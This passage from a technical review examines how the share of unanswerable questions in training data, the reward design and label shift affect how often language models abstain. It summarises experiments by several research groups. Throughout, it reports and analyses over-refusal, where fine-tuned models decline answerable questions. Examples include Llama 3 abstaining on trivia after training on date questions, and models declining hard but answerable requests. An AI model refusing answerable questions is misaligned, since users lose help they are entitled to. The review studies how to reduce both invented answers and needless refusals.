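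A developer who wants a 75% confidence threshold would therefore set the penalty to 3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to 67%. Even with a fixed threshold, the training share can affect whether the model answers, because the chance of being right is (1 − q)a and q can depend on that share.

These formulas give the behaviour that would earn the most reward, but training may not produce it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that initially got 70.1% of its grade-school maths problems right when it answered. They rewarded "I don't know" as well as correct answers. For a problem with that chance of success, abstaining earns more reward on average once its reward exceeds 70.1% of the reward for a correct answer. A model following the ideal rule would make this comparison separately for each problem,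 but comparing the average rewards roughly predicted how a whole run would end. When answering earned more on average, the model answered more than 20% of new problems at the end of every run. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, it answered 20% or fewer at the end of every run. This is probably because an update on one question also changes the model's tendency to abstain on others.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained separate models with different rewards for abstaining, while keeping the reward at +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered almost everything. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, the fraction of questions answered. Raising it further, as far as 0, made little difference, although the ideal threshold for answering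 rises from a 5% chance of being right to 50% over that range.

He and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO, a popular training algorithm. GRPO samples several replies to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the replies are abstentions and half are wrong answers, this division turns the rewards into +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the size of the penalty rarely had any effect.

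They then removed the division, changed how the rewards scale, and trained a small model that takes a target accuracy in its prompt. Its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target went from 10% to 90%. With the older method, the rate hardly changed. In a smaller experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), making the reward depend on the requested threshold seemed to help, but the 99% confidence interval for the gain included zero.

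### When the training share matters less

The share has little effect when the two kinds of question are easy to tell apart. If a customer asks the dishwasher assistant who won last night's football match, the likelihood ratio may be in the thousands, and the assistant should abstain at any of the three shares. The share also has less effect when the bell curves are further apart. The table gives the results of keeping the 50% cutoff when the real share is 10%.

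| Distance between the means | Wrong decisions at the 50% cutoff | Wrong decisions at the best cutoff | Change in t from the 50% cutoff to the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 9.9% | 69% to 4.5% |
| 2.07 | 15% | 6.7% | 85% to 49% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 98% to 93% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 99.9% to 99.6% |

At a distance of 1, it is best to answer almost everything, while at a distance of 6, either cutoff works well. A mismatched share therefore does the most harm on questions that only a careful reader could identify as unanswerable, such as one about a setting that the manual mentions but never explains.

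A model's tendency to abstain before fine-tuning is another complication. Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, factual questions without any documents, and it abstained on 15.4% of them. After they fine-tuned it with an answer as the target for every question, it abstained on none. This fits the log-odds formula, because when the training share of unanswerable questions is zero, ln(π / (1 − π)) is minus infinity and the model should never abstain.

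Shi and colleagues saw a less complete change. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems. After training with no unanswerable problems, it still abstained on 8%. Some of its earlier tendency to abstain remained, so the training share alone could not have predicted its behaviour.

Training can also stop before the model's scores settle. With at least 10% unanswerable problems in the mix, two of Shi and colleagues' models often reached a steady, high abstention rate on unanswerable problems within 50 steps, while another, Qwen2.5-7B, took 100 to 150. A developer who stopped all three at step 50 could get quite different thresholds from the same data. The best threshold may also move during reinforcement learning. As the model gets better at solving answerable problems, a rises, and the model should need more evidence before it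 abstains.

### The share among unfamiliar questions

Whether a model abstains may depend less on the overall share of unanswerable questions in training than on the replies it learned for unfamiliar ones. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model is asked about something it hardly knows, it gives the kind of reply it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. Training cannot easily teach it the separate answer to each of those questions, so it learns a general response to all of them.

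They tested this on trivia questions with Llama 2 7B. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as test questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

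The last two copies had the same training share but behaved very differently because their "I don't know" targets were assigned differently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar. If only those 200 have "I don't know" as the target, the share is 20% overall, but 100% among unfamiliar questions and zero among familiar ones. If the developer instead assigns the 200 targets at random across all 1,000 questions, the share is about 20% in both groups, and the model learns to ignore familiarity.

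Kang and colleagues got a similar result with multiple-choice questions. When B was the correct answer to half of the unfamiliar training questions and C to the other half, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. The model still favoured the correct answer on familiar questions.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because familiarity is part of the evidence. A developer can therefore change the overall share without changing the threshold for unfamiliar questions. Suppose a training set has 200 unfamiliar questions, half with "I don't know" as the target, and 100 familiar questions with answers. The overall share is 33%, and a well-fitted model gives an unfamiliar question a score of 50%. Adding 600 more familiar questions with answers reduces the overall share to 11%, but the score for an unfamiliar question is still 50%. In the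 formula, π / (1 − π) falls from 1/2 to 1/8, but L rises from 2 to 8 and cancels the change, because unfamiliar questions are now a smaller part of the answerable ones.

A developer who wants a model to abstain less often on unfamiliar questions would therefore need to add unfamiliar questions that have answers to the training data. For an assistant that works from documents, these might be questions about obscure products whose manuals contain the answer. Kang and colleagues leave open how a model treats partly familiar questions, where the threshold may matter most.

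### Conflicting labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, give another explanation for over-refusal. They examined R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to every question the original model got wrong. They report that this kind of training reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, partly because the model abstained on questions it could have answered. They attribute the over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

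A static conflict occurs when two questions look nearly the same to the model but have different kinds of training target. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, but gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The training data therefore pair the O'Hare question with "Chicago" and the Rockford question with "I don't know". A model that cannot distinguish the two questions well may abstain on both.

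To estimate how common this is, they compared the model's internal representations of the questions. They matched each question whose target was "I don't know" with the most similar question that had kept its answer. Even with a strict similarity cutoff of 0.97 out of 1, they found many such pairs.

A static conflict is a region where the bell curves described above overlap. The two targets pull the score in opposite directions, and the share of questions in that region with the target "I don't know" determines the final score. The training share matters most where conflicts are common, so the two are not really rival explanations.

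The model changes during training while the targets stay fixed, which creates a dynamic conflict. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a question about how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The original model answers 1, which is wrong, so the target becomes "I don't know". Partway through training, the model would correctly answer 3, but training continues to teach it to abstain. This would make the model too cautious even if the share of unanswerable questions in training matched the share in real use.

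As evidence, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered well, then tested it on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the probability the model gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. This probably overstates the problem, because the count includes even tiny rises, which may not turn a wrong answer into a right one. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, the fraction of sampled answers that were correct rose for only about 12% of the comparable questions.

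As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues drop wrongly answered questions on which the model improves during a trial round of training. They then keep the answers the model is surest of and assign "I don't know" to the questions where it is least sure. This reduced wrong answers in seven of eight comparisons with the simpler method, but it also reduced correct answers in seven of the eight. On MMLU, Llama 3's wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6% of questions, and its correct answers from 63.9% to 53.3%. The remedy improved their combined score for reliability and helpfulness, but these figures don't show that it made the model abstain less on questions it could answer.

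The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the conflicts from that of the training share. In every training set with "I don't know" targets, those targets made up 80% of the total. With the bell curves from the dishwasher example, training at that share would move the cutoff enough to raise f from 15% to 36%.

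## Experiments that varied the share of unanswerable training examples

Researchers could isolate the effect of the training share by training several copies of one model on data that differ only in the share of unanswerable questions, then comparing how often the copies abstain. If the threshold theory is right, the true abstention rate (t) and the false abstention rate (f) should both rise with the training share. Five experiments come fairly close to this design. Three used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy target replies, and two used reinforcement learning.

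### Relabelling answers as "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions from retrieved documents. They made three versions of a 2,000-question training set, once with questions from Musique and once with questions from HotpotQA. The first version kept every answer. In the second, they changed the answers to 400 random questions to "I don't know". In the third, they made the same change to 400 questions whose documents lacked sufficient context. The training share was therefore 0% in the first version and 20% in the other two. They tested each model on 500 questions from the same dataset, with these results:

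| Training | Musique: correct / abstained / wrong | HotpotQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 9.2% / 44.2% |
| Every answer kept | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% | 43.4% / 0% / 56.6% |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 23.0% / 1.2% / 75.8% | 41.6% / 0.8% / 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for 20%, all with insufficient context | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% | 41.2% / 2.0% / 56.8% |

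The models trained at a 20% share abstained a little more than those trained at 0%, but much less than Mistral had before fine-tuning. More than half of the test questions lacked sufficient context. Even if every abstention fell on one of those, t would be only about 4%. On Musique, the "I don't know" labels also lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 points but raised abstentions by only 1 or 2 points, so most of the lost correct answers became wrong ones.

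The low abstention rate is less surprising given that the "I don't know" labels were assigned at random. When 20% of questions have that label, a well-fitted model gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% on every question. If it always chooses its most probable reply, it will abstain only when no single answer reaches 20%.

The third version should have worked better, but it also trained the model to answer many questions that lacked sufficient context. Because the HotpotQA examples came from the development set, roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 lacked sufficient context, and only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target. A model that recognised insufficient context perfectly would therefore give "I don't know" a probability of about 36% on such questions, and would still answer whenever another response was more probable.

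This probably doesn't explain everything, because on hard questions the best answer often has a probability below 36%. The way the models were chosen may also have mattered. Joren and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each pass through the data and kept the one with the most correct answers, which favours copies that guess over copies that abstain. They note that different copies gave very different results. Training was also short, at 125 updates for the chosen Musique models and 250 for the HotpotQA ones.

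### Date questions that spread to trivia

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite, that a tiny share of unanswerable training questions made a model abstain on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions and replies with almost no refusals. They added questions that depend on the current date or on events after the model's training data ends, each with a reply explaining why the model can't answer. One test question of this kind is about last month's unemployment rate in Australia.

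They wrote about 2,000 of these examples and trained models with 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of them. The examples made up a much smaller share of the training data, about 0.4% when 200 were used and under 4% when all 2,000 were used.

As the number of date questions grew, abstention on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to 15%. Abstention on other kinds of requests that the model should decline, including some harmful ones, rose from about 40% to 50%. Both rates were already rising at 200 examples. Some abstentions on trivia may have been justified, since a small model doesn't know many of the answers. But the training examples contained no information about which trivia answers the model knew.

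A low overall share of unanswerable examples can have this effect if they make up most of one kind of training example. Alpaca consists largely of instructions to write or explain something, so a short factual question about a named person or event may have looked more like the added date questions than like most of Alpaca. If so, the share of unanswerable examples was high among the training examples similar to that question.

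The next experiment supports this explanation. For each date question, Jain and colleagues added one contrast example, an answerable question made to resemble an unanswerable one. They based these on news articles from 1990 to 2020 and included full dates, so that the events fell within the model's training period. With the contrast examples, abstention on trivia and the other requests no longer rose. Adding 2,000 contrast examples lowered the share of unanswerable questions in the whole training set only from about 3.7% to 3.6%, but lowered it among questions about news events from nearly 100% to about 50%.

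The contrast examples may also have taught the fine-tuned model to invent answers to unfamiliar questions, because Jain and colleagues used a language model to write the answers and told it to make up information where necessary. Inventing answers would reduce abstention on trivia, as would better judgement, so counting abstentions can't distinguish the two. Both sides of the comparison also used refusal tokens, which are special markers for controlling abstention after training.

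In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues used far fewer contrast examples. They added about 10,000 requests that a model should decline to UltraChat, a set of roughly 200,000 conversations. They then tested the model on 379 answerable questions that resembled those requests:

| Training data | False abstention rate on the 379 questions |
|---|---|
| UltraChat alone | 1.3% |
| With 10,000 requests to decline | 31.8% |
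| With about 1,000 contrast examples as well | 18.2% |

Adding one contrast example for every ten refusals cut false abstentions by over 40%. The model still declined the requests it should decline about as often as before, with changes of between −6 and +3 points depending on the type of request. These 379 questions are deliberately hard, so f would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

The stage of training mattered as well as the share. When Jain and colleagues added 2,000 date questions to UltraChat's supervised fine-tuning data, a share of about 1%, the model abstained on 66.8% of new date questions, up from 12.1%. When they instead added 2,000 to the 60,000 examples used for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, it abstained on only 21.6%, even though the share was higher, at about 3%.

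### Requests that no tool can meet

Some models can call software functions, such as one that adds two numbers. If a user asks for 1 + 2 and the only available function multiplies, the model should make no call. Here too, the supplied material lacks what the model needs, and making no call is a form of abstention.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, noticed that fine-tuning small models on ordinary function calls made them better at choosing functions but worse at recognising when none was suitable. To counter this, they removed the correct function from the list of options in some training examples and changed the target to an empty list. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct several times on 10,000 examples, varying the share that were altered.

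A higher share of unanswerable examples made the model better at not calling a function when none fitted the request, but worse at making correct calls when one did. Overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test, peaked at a share of about 10%. Lin and colleagues used a similar share for their released models, adding 7,500 altered examples to a set of 60,000, or 11% of the total. Those models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, made no call on 72%, 69% and 73% of the requests that no function fitted.

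A 10% share scored best on this leaderboard, whose overall score is a weighted average of several categories. A higher share would probably score best if the leaderboard gave more weight to requests that no function fits. Lin and colleagues warn that the best share may vary with the model and the training data.

### Unanswerable maths problems

Shi and colleagues tested the widest range of shares on more than one model. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 competition maths problems with unanswerable versions, then used reinforcement learning to train four small models on each mix. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The table gives approximate averages over three sets of unanswerable questions and five sets of answerable maths problems.

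| Model | t at 0% and 1% | t at 10% | t at 30% | t at 50% | Accuracy on answerable problems, from 0% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Under 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 55% to 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | 50–53% at every share |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | – | 98% | 36% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% | 49% to 43% |

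The figures for a 0% share are probably too high, because in the separate results for each test set, Llama abstained on at most 1% of the unanswerable questions at that share.

When 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, all four models behaved much as they did with none. At 10%, three of them abstained on 70% to 99% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still abstained on only 4% of unanswerable school-level word problems and 1% of the altered competition problems, though its rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 16% to 35%. Its average abstention rate rose to 90% when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

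These results allow a rough test of the bell-curve model from the dishwasher example. Suppose that a model solves half of the answerable problems, which is about right for the two Qwen models without "Instruct" in their names. With the reward that Shi and colleagues used, the ideal likelihood ratio for abstaining is then 49.5 at a training share of 1%, 4.5 at 10%, 1.17 at 30% and 0.5 at 50%. If the distance between the bell curves is set to match each model's abstention rate at 10%, the formula predicts the rates at the other shares:

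| Training share | Qwen2.5-7B: predicted t | Observed | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: predicted t | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | Under 20% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 80% (matched) | 80% | 15% (matched) | 15% |
| 30% | 91% | 95% | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 88% | 95% |

The formula works well for Qwen2.5-7B at shares of 10% and above, but it predicts far more abstention at 1% than occurred. For the smaller model, abstention rose much more sharply between 10% and 30% than predicted. Both errors would make sense if the models needed a minimum number of unanswerable problems before they learned to abstain at all. Reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only when the model gives that reply to an unanswerable problem, which seldom happens if both the reply and the problems are rare.

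The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. When 10% of the training examples were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable problems fell by 2 to 4 points in every model. It fell by about 2 points even in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had hardly learned to abstain, but nearly all of that drop was on a test with only 40 problems, so it may be due to chance.

Accuracy also may not reflect false abstentions, because it stays the same when a model abstains on an answerable problem it would have got wrong. After training with no unanswerable problems, Llama solved only 11% of the answerable olympiad problems, so it could have abstained on most of the rest without lowering its accuracy. Shi and colleagues did not report f, so it could be much larger than the fall in accuracy.

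The high abstention rates on factual questions should also be read with caution. After training on maths alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they did not test the answerable questions in the original collection, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything outside maths would have scored 100%. This possibility needs checking because abstention spread from date questions to trivia in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

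The labels were also imperfect. Shi and colleagues had o3-mini alter the problems, and it did so properly in about 87% of the cases they checked. At a training share of 50%, up to 6.5% of all training problems may therefore have been ones where the trained model was rewarded for saying "I don't know" even though the problem still had an answer or was broken in an obvious way. A higher share produces more of these errors, some of which teach the model to abstain on answerable problems.

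### Questions about a missing person

*Omni-Persona* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images and sound as well as text. The model receives four personal profiles, each with a photo, a voice recording and some text. It must answer a question about a person, whom it might have to identify from another photo or recording. In 359 of the 750 test questions (48%), none of the profiles belongs to that person, so the model should abstain.

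They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by reinforcement learning with different ratios of answerable to unanswerable questions. The results at the two ends of the range were far apart:

| Answerable : unanswerable in training | Training share | t | Correct answers to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 39.6% | 34.0% |
| 1:0 | 0% | 0.6% | 43.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 63.0% | 24.3% |

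Training with no unanswerable questions almost eliminated abstention. Training with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions raised abstention well above its original level, but the model then answered fewer answerable questions correctly than before training. Oh and colleagues favour a ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions between 1:0.6 and 1:0.8, or 38 to 44% unanswerable, because it preserved more of the correct answers.

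Even a share that high didn't guarantee more abstention. In their main experiments, about 37.5% of the training examples were unanswerable, yet reinforcement learning lowered t in all four models they trained. It fell from 39.6% to 26.7% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 22.6% to 7.2% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with about the same share left t unchanged in three of the four models.

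Changing the rewards while holding the share at 37.5% also had large effects. In each of these runs, a correct answer earned +1:

| Reward for a correct abstention | Reward for a false abstention | Reward for answering an unanswerable question | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 28.8% | 10.8% |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 26.7% | 15.3% |

By Elkan's rule, a model that always answers answerable questions correctly should use a threshold of 50% in all three cases, because the right decision gains equally over the wrong one for both kinds of question. The gain is 2 points in the first row and 1.5 points in the other two. However, t in the second row was less than a third of t in the others. The real model got well under half of the answerable questions right, so its ideal thresholds may have differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the training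 didn't reach them.

Oh and colleagues also rewarded the model for pointing to the profile that held the right person. When they removed that reward, t rose to 61.3% and f to 39.1%. With the same model and training share, different rewards produced true abstention rates from 8.4% to 61.3%, nearly as wide a range as changing the share from 0% to 50% produced.

### Holding the share fixed

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no earlier training as an assistant, on 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals (14.5% of the total). They kept the number of refusals constant and changed the answers in the ordinary replies to vary how many of the facts the model had already learned before fine-tuning.

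To test the model's knowledge, the researchers turned each factual claim into five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects.

| Known facts in the ordinary replies | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Abstentions on 500 other subjects |
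|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 (0.8%) | 22 (4.4%) |
| 50% | 13 (2.6%) | 45 (9.0%) |
| 100% | 214 (42.8%) | 97 (19.4%) |

With the same number of refusals, abstention on biographies rose more than fiftyfold. This fits the argument by Kang and colleagues that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses it was trained to give to such questions. When the ordinary replies contain only facts the model knows, it is trained to answer questions within its knowledge and refuse those beyond it. When the replies include facts it doesn't know, it also learns to answer questions beyond its knowledge.

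Making half of the facts unknown was enough to remove most of the abstentions on biographies. The training sets still differed in the average number of claims per reply, which was 16.5 when all the facts were known and 12.6 when none were.

The result suggests another reason why Mistral abstained so little in the experiment by Joren and colleagues. In their third training set, about 720 HotpotQA questions with insufficient context still had an answer as the target. These may have taught Mistral to guess, which would have weakened the effect of the 400 "I don't know" labels.

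### Comparing the results

The table compares the five experiments that changed the training share.

| Experiment | Training share | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Effect on answerable questions | Unanswerable share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, supervised | 0% to 20% | From 0% to at most 4% | 2 to 8 points fewer correct answers over the whole test | About 55% |
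| Jain and colleagues, supervised | 0% to under 4% | From 40% to 50%, on types other than date questions | f on trivia from 0% to 15% | Each kind scored separately |
| Lin and colleagues, supervised | Varied within 10,000 examples | Rose with the share | Fewer correct function calls | Weighted mix of categories |
| Shi and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 0% to 50% | From under 25% to over 80% in all four models | Accuracy up to 11 points lower | Each kind scored separately |
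| Oh and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 0% to 50% | From 0.6% to 63.0% | Correct answers from 43.0% to 24.3% | 48% |

Abstention rose with the share of unanswerable training examples in all five experiments, as the theory predicts, but the size of the rise varied widely, and the share was a poor guide to how often a model would abstain. Mistral abstained on 1 or 2% of questions at a share of 20%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on about nine in ten unanswerable questions at a share of 10%. The theory doesn't require the abstention rate to match the training share, since abstention also depends on how well the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But abstention also varied greatly with the rewards, the stage of training and the answers to similar questions, even when the share was fixed or nearly fixed.

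Another problem is that three of the experiments changed two things at once. Joren and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant, so each unanswerable example replaced an answerable one. At a share of 50%, the models in the maths experiment had only half as many answerable problems to learn from, which may explain some of their lost accuracy. Shi and colleagues could have checked this by training another copy of the model on those 20,000 answerable problems alone. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by adding examples instead, though this made the training set larger.

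All of these models were small, with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the maths experiment, the three larger models responded to a lower share of unanswerable examples than the smallest one did. If that pattern continues, a leading model might learn to abstain when a much smaller share of its training examples are unanswerable, but these experiments didn't test any leading models.

None of the five varied the training share and the test share independently, which would show directly how much a mismatch lowers scores. But when a study reports results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, readers can estimate the score at any test share by reweighting the two groups, assuming the questions within each group stay the same.

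These comparisons use a score that counts correct answers and correct abstentions equally. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the model trained with a 50% share of unanswerable questions scores higher than the one trained with none if more than 23% of test questions are unanswerable. Below 23%, the model trained with none, which almost never abstains, scores higher. For Qwen2.5-7B in the maths experiment, training at a 10% share gives a higher score than training at 0% if more than about 3% of test questions are unanswerable. This break-even point is much lower because learning to abstain only slightly reduced the number of questions that model answered correctly.

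At the dishwasher company's real share of 2%, both calculations favour training with no unanswerable questions, but by very different margins. Per 1,000 questions, the maths model trained at a 10% share would avoid about 16 invented answers and lose about 27 correct ones. The profile model trained at a 50% share would avoid about 12 invented answers and lose about 183 correct ones. Including unanswerable questions at these shares is worthwhile for the maths model if an invented answer is about twice as bad as a lost correct one, and for the profile model only if it is about 15 times as bad.

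## Label shift and other ways real questions differ from training questions

The break-even calculations for the maths and profile models assumed that only the share of unanswerable questions changes and that the questions within each group stay the same. Statisticians call this label shift. Real questions can also differ from training questions in ways that changing the threshold won't fix.

### Three kinds of shift

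Each question belongs to one of two classes, answerable or unanswerable. In label shift, the fraction of questions in each class, P(class), differs between training and real use, but the mix of questions within each class, P(question | class), stays the same. For example, if 5% of the answerable training questions are about a blocked drain, then 5% of the answerable questions customers ask must be too, regardless of how many unanswerable questions they ask.

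*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia. An outbreak makes the disease more common but doesn't change its symptoms, so a patient with a cough is more likely than before to have pneumonia.

In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the right decision for each question does not. In concept shift, the right decision for the same question changes, for example because the company has added a page to the manual. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish the three roughly as follows:

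| | Share of each class | Questions within each class | Probability that a given question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Covariate shift | May change | Change | Same |
| Concept shift | May change | Change | Changes |

The last entry for label shift follows from Bayes' rule, because the probability depends on the share as well as on the question. Suppose the dishwasher company has 1,000 training questions, all about either noise or error codes. The share of unanswerable questions then falls from 50% to 30%, through either label shift or covariate shift:

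| | Training | After label shift | After covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise questions, unanswerable / answerable | 400 / 200 | 240 / 280 | 80 / 40 |
| Error-code questions, unanswerable / answerable | 100 / 300 | 60 / 420 | 220 / 660 |
| Overall share | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that a noise question is unanswerable | 67% | 46% | 67% |

After label shift, 80% of unanswerable questions and 40% of answerable ones are still about noise. But there are now 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones, so most noise questions have answers. If both errors are equally bad and the assistant can't tell which noise questions have answers, it should stop abstaining on them. After covariate shift, customers ask about noise less often, but the assistant should still abstain when they do. Its old scores are still correct, so adjusting them to the new share would be a mistake.

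A perfect reader of the manual would make the same decisions whatever the share of unanswerable questions, because whether the manual answers a question doesn't depend on what other customers ask. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that label shift and covariate shift can both hold at once when the input fully determines the class. The probability that a question is unanswerable changes only for a model that reduces each question to imperfect evidence, such as a score. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), label shift still holds after this kind of simplification, but covariate shift may not. Setting a threshold therefore only requires that the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

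The terminology varies between papers. González and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for label shift and list "target shift" and "global drift" among its other names. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) instead uses "label shift" for inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) calls this "semantic shift".

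### Six hard cases

**Fewer out-of-scope requests from the same mix of users.** This is label shift if every kind of out-of-scope request becomes rarer in the same proportion. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a similar change at a bank, where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage but read the same as before. Under label shift, no other use of the same score would do better than moving the threshold. But if the company adds a notice about what its assistant covers, and people stop asking about football while still asking about delivery dates, the remaining unanswerable questions are harder to recognise and the true abstention rate (t) falls.

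Suppose the assistant's search tool fails at random, missing the right page for 5% of the questions the manual covers, and a faulty update raises this to 20%, regardless of topic. The answerable class loses a random sample of its questions, so its mix stays the same, but search failures make up more of the unanswerable class. If 20 of 1,000 questions are outside the manual, search failures rise from 49 to 196, or from 71% to 91% of all unanswerable questions.

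This is label shift only if the assistant's scores have the same distribution for search failures as for questions outside the manual. Results from Asai and Choi suggest that such types can differ. Their model for Natural Questions misjudged 24% of the unanswerable questions that were factual but came with the wrong page, but only 7% of those that were vague or malformed. A lower threshold for abstaining should still help, since the share of unanswerable questions has tripled.

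When a retriever fails mostly on rare topics, the kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the question alone, this is concept shift, because the right response to a question about, say, a discontinued dishwasher has changed from answering to abstaining. If the input also includes the retrieved pages, it is covariate shift, because the right decision for each combination of question and pages is the same as before. A single threshold can't correct the shift well, since the assistant needs to abstain more readily on rare topics but not on common ones.

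Some users invent nonsense questions, such as one about the dishwasher's "moon mode". That question was always unanswerable, but nobody used to ask it, so this is covariate shift confined to the unanswerable class. A lower threshold for abstaining may catch some of these questions, but it also causes more needless abstentions for everyone else. The improvement may not last, because people who are trying to provoke errors will look for questions that still get past the threshold.

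**A product launch.** The company releases a dishwasher that customers control from a phone, but hasn't yet added its manual to the assistant's documents, and customers ask how to connect the dishwasher to their phones. This is also covariate shift, with a kind of unanswerable question that never appeared in training. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift requires training examples of every class that occurs in use. The training data has examples of the broad class "unanswerable", but would have none for a separate class of phone questions. Changing the threshold works only if the model already gives these questions unusually high scores, perhaps because the documents never mention phones. Otherwise the company needs to add new training examples or, better, add the manual to the documents.

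A model update can cause concept shift. If the new model can correctly answer questions its predecessor couldn't, the right decision for those questions changes from abstaining to answering. Suppose the old model couldn't answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one can answer 100 of those. If the new model still gives all 400 the same abstention score, a threshold that lets through the 100 correct answers also lets through 300 wrong ones. The developer would need to find out which questions the new model can answer correctly and retrain it to abstain on the rest.

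Test sets can go out of date in the same way. *DeclineCraft* (2026) takes unanswerable questions from pages published after a cut-off date, but later models may have seen those pages in training. To check for this, it asks models the questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate, at 19.8%, and its published knowledge cut-off is earlier than all the pages. Models without a published cut-off did no better, so the check found no evidence that they had learned the pages.

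### Handwritten and synthetic questions

The main objection to assuming label shift is that developers rarely train on real unanswerable questions. Instead, they pay people to write unanswerable questions or have a language model alter answerable ones. These questions may differ from the ones customers ask in many ways besides how often they occur.

Asai and Choi compared the crowdworkers' questions in SQuAD 2.0 with those in Natural Questions and TyDi QA, which came from people who wanted to know the answers. They measured how accurately models could tell whether a question was answerable, first from the question alone and then with the accompanying text:

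| Dataset | Always choosing the commoner class | Question alone | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

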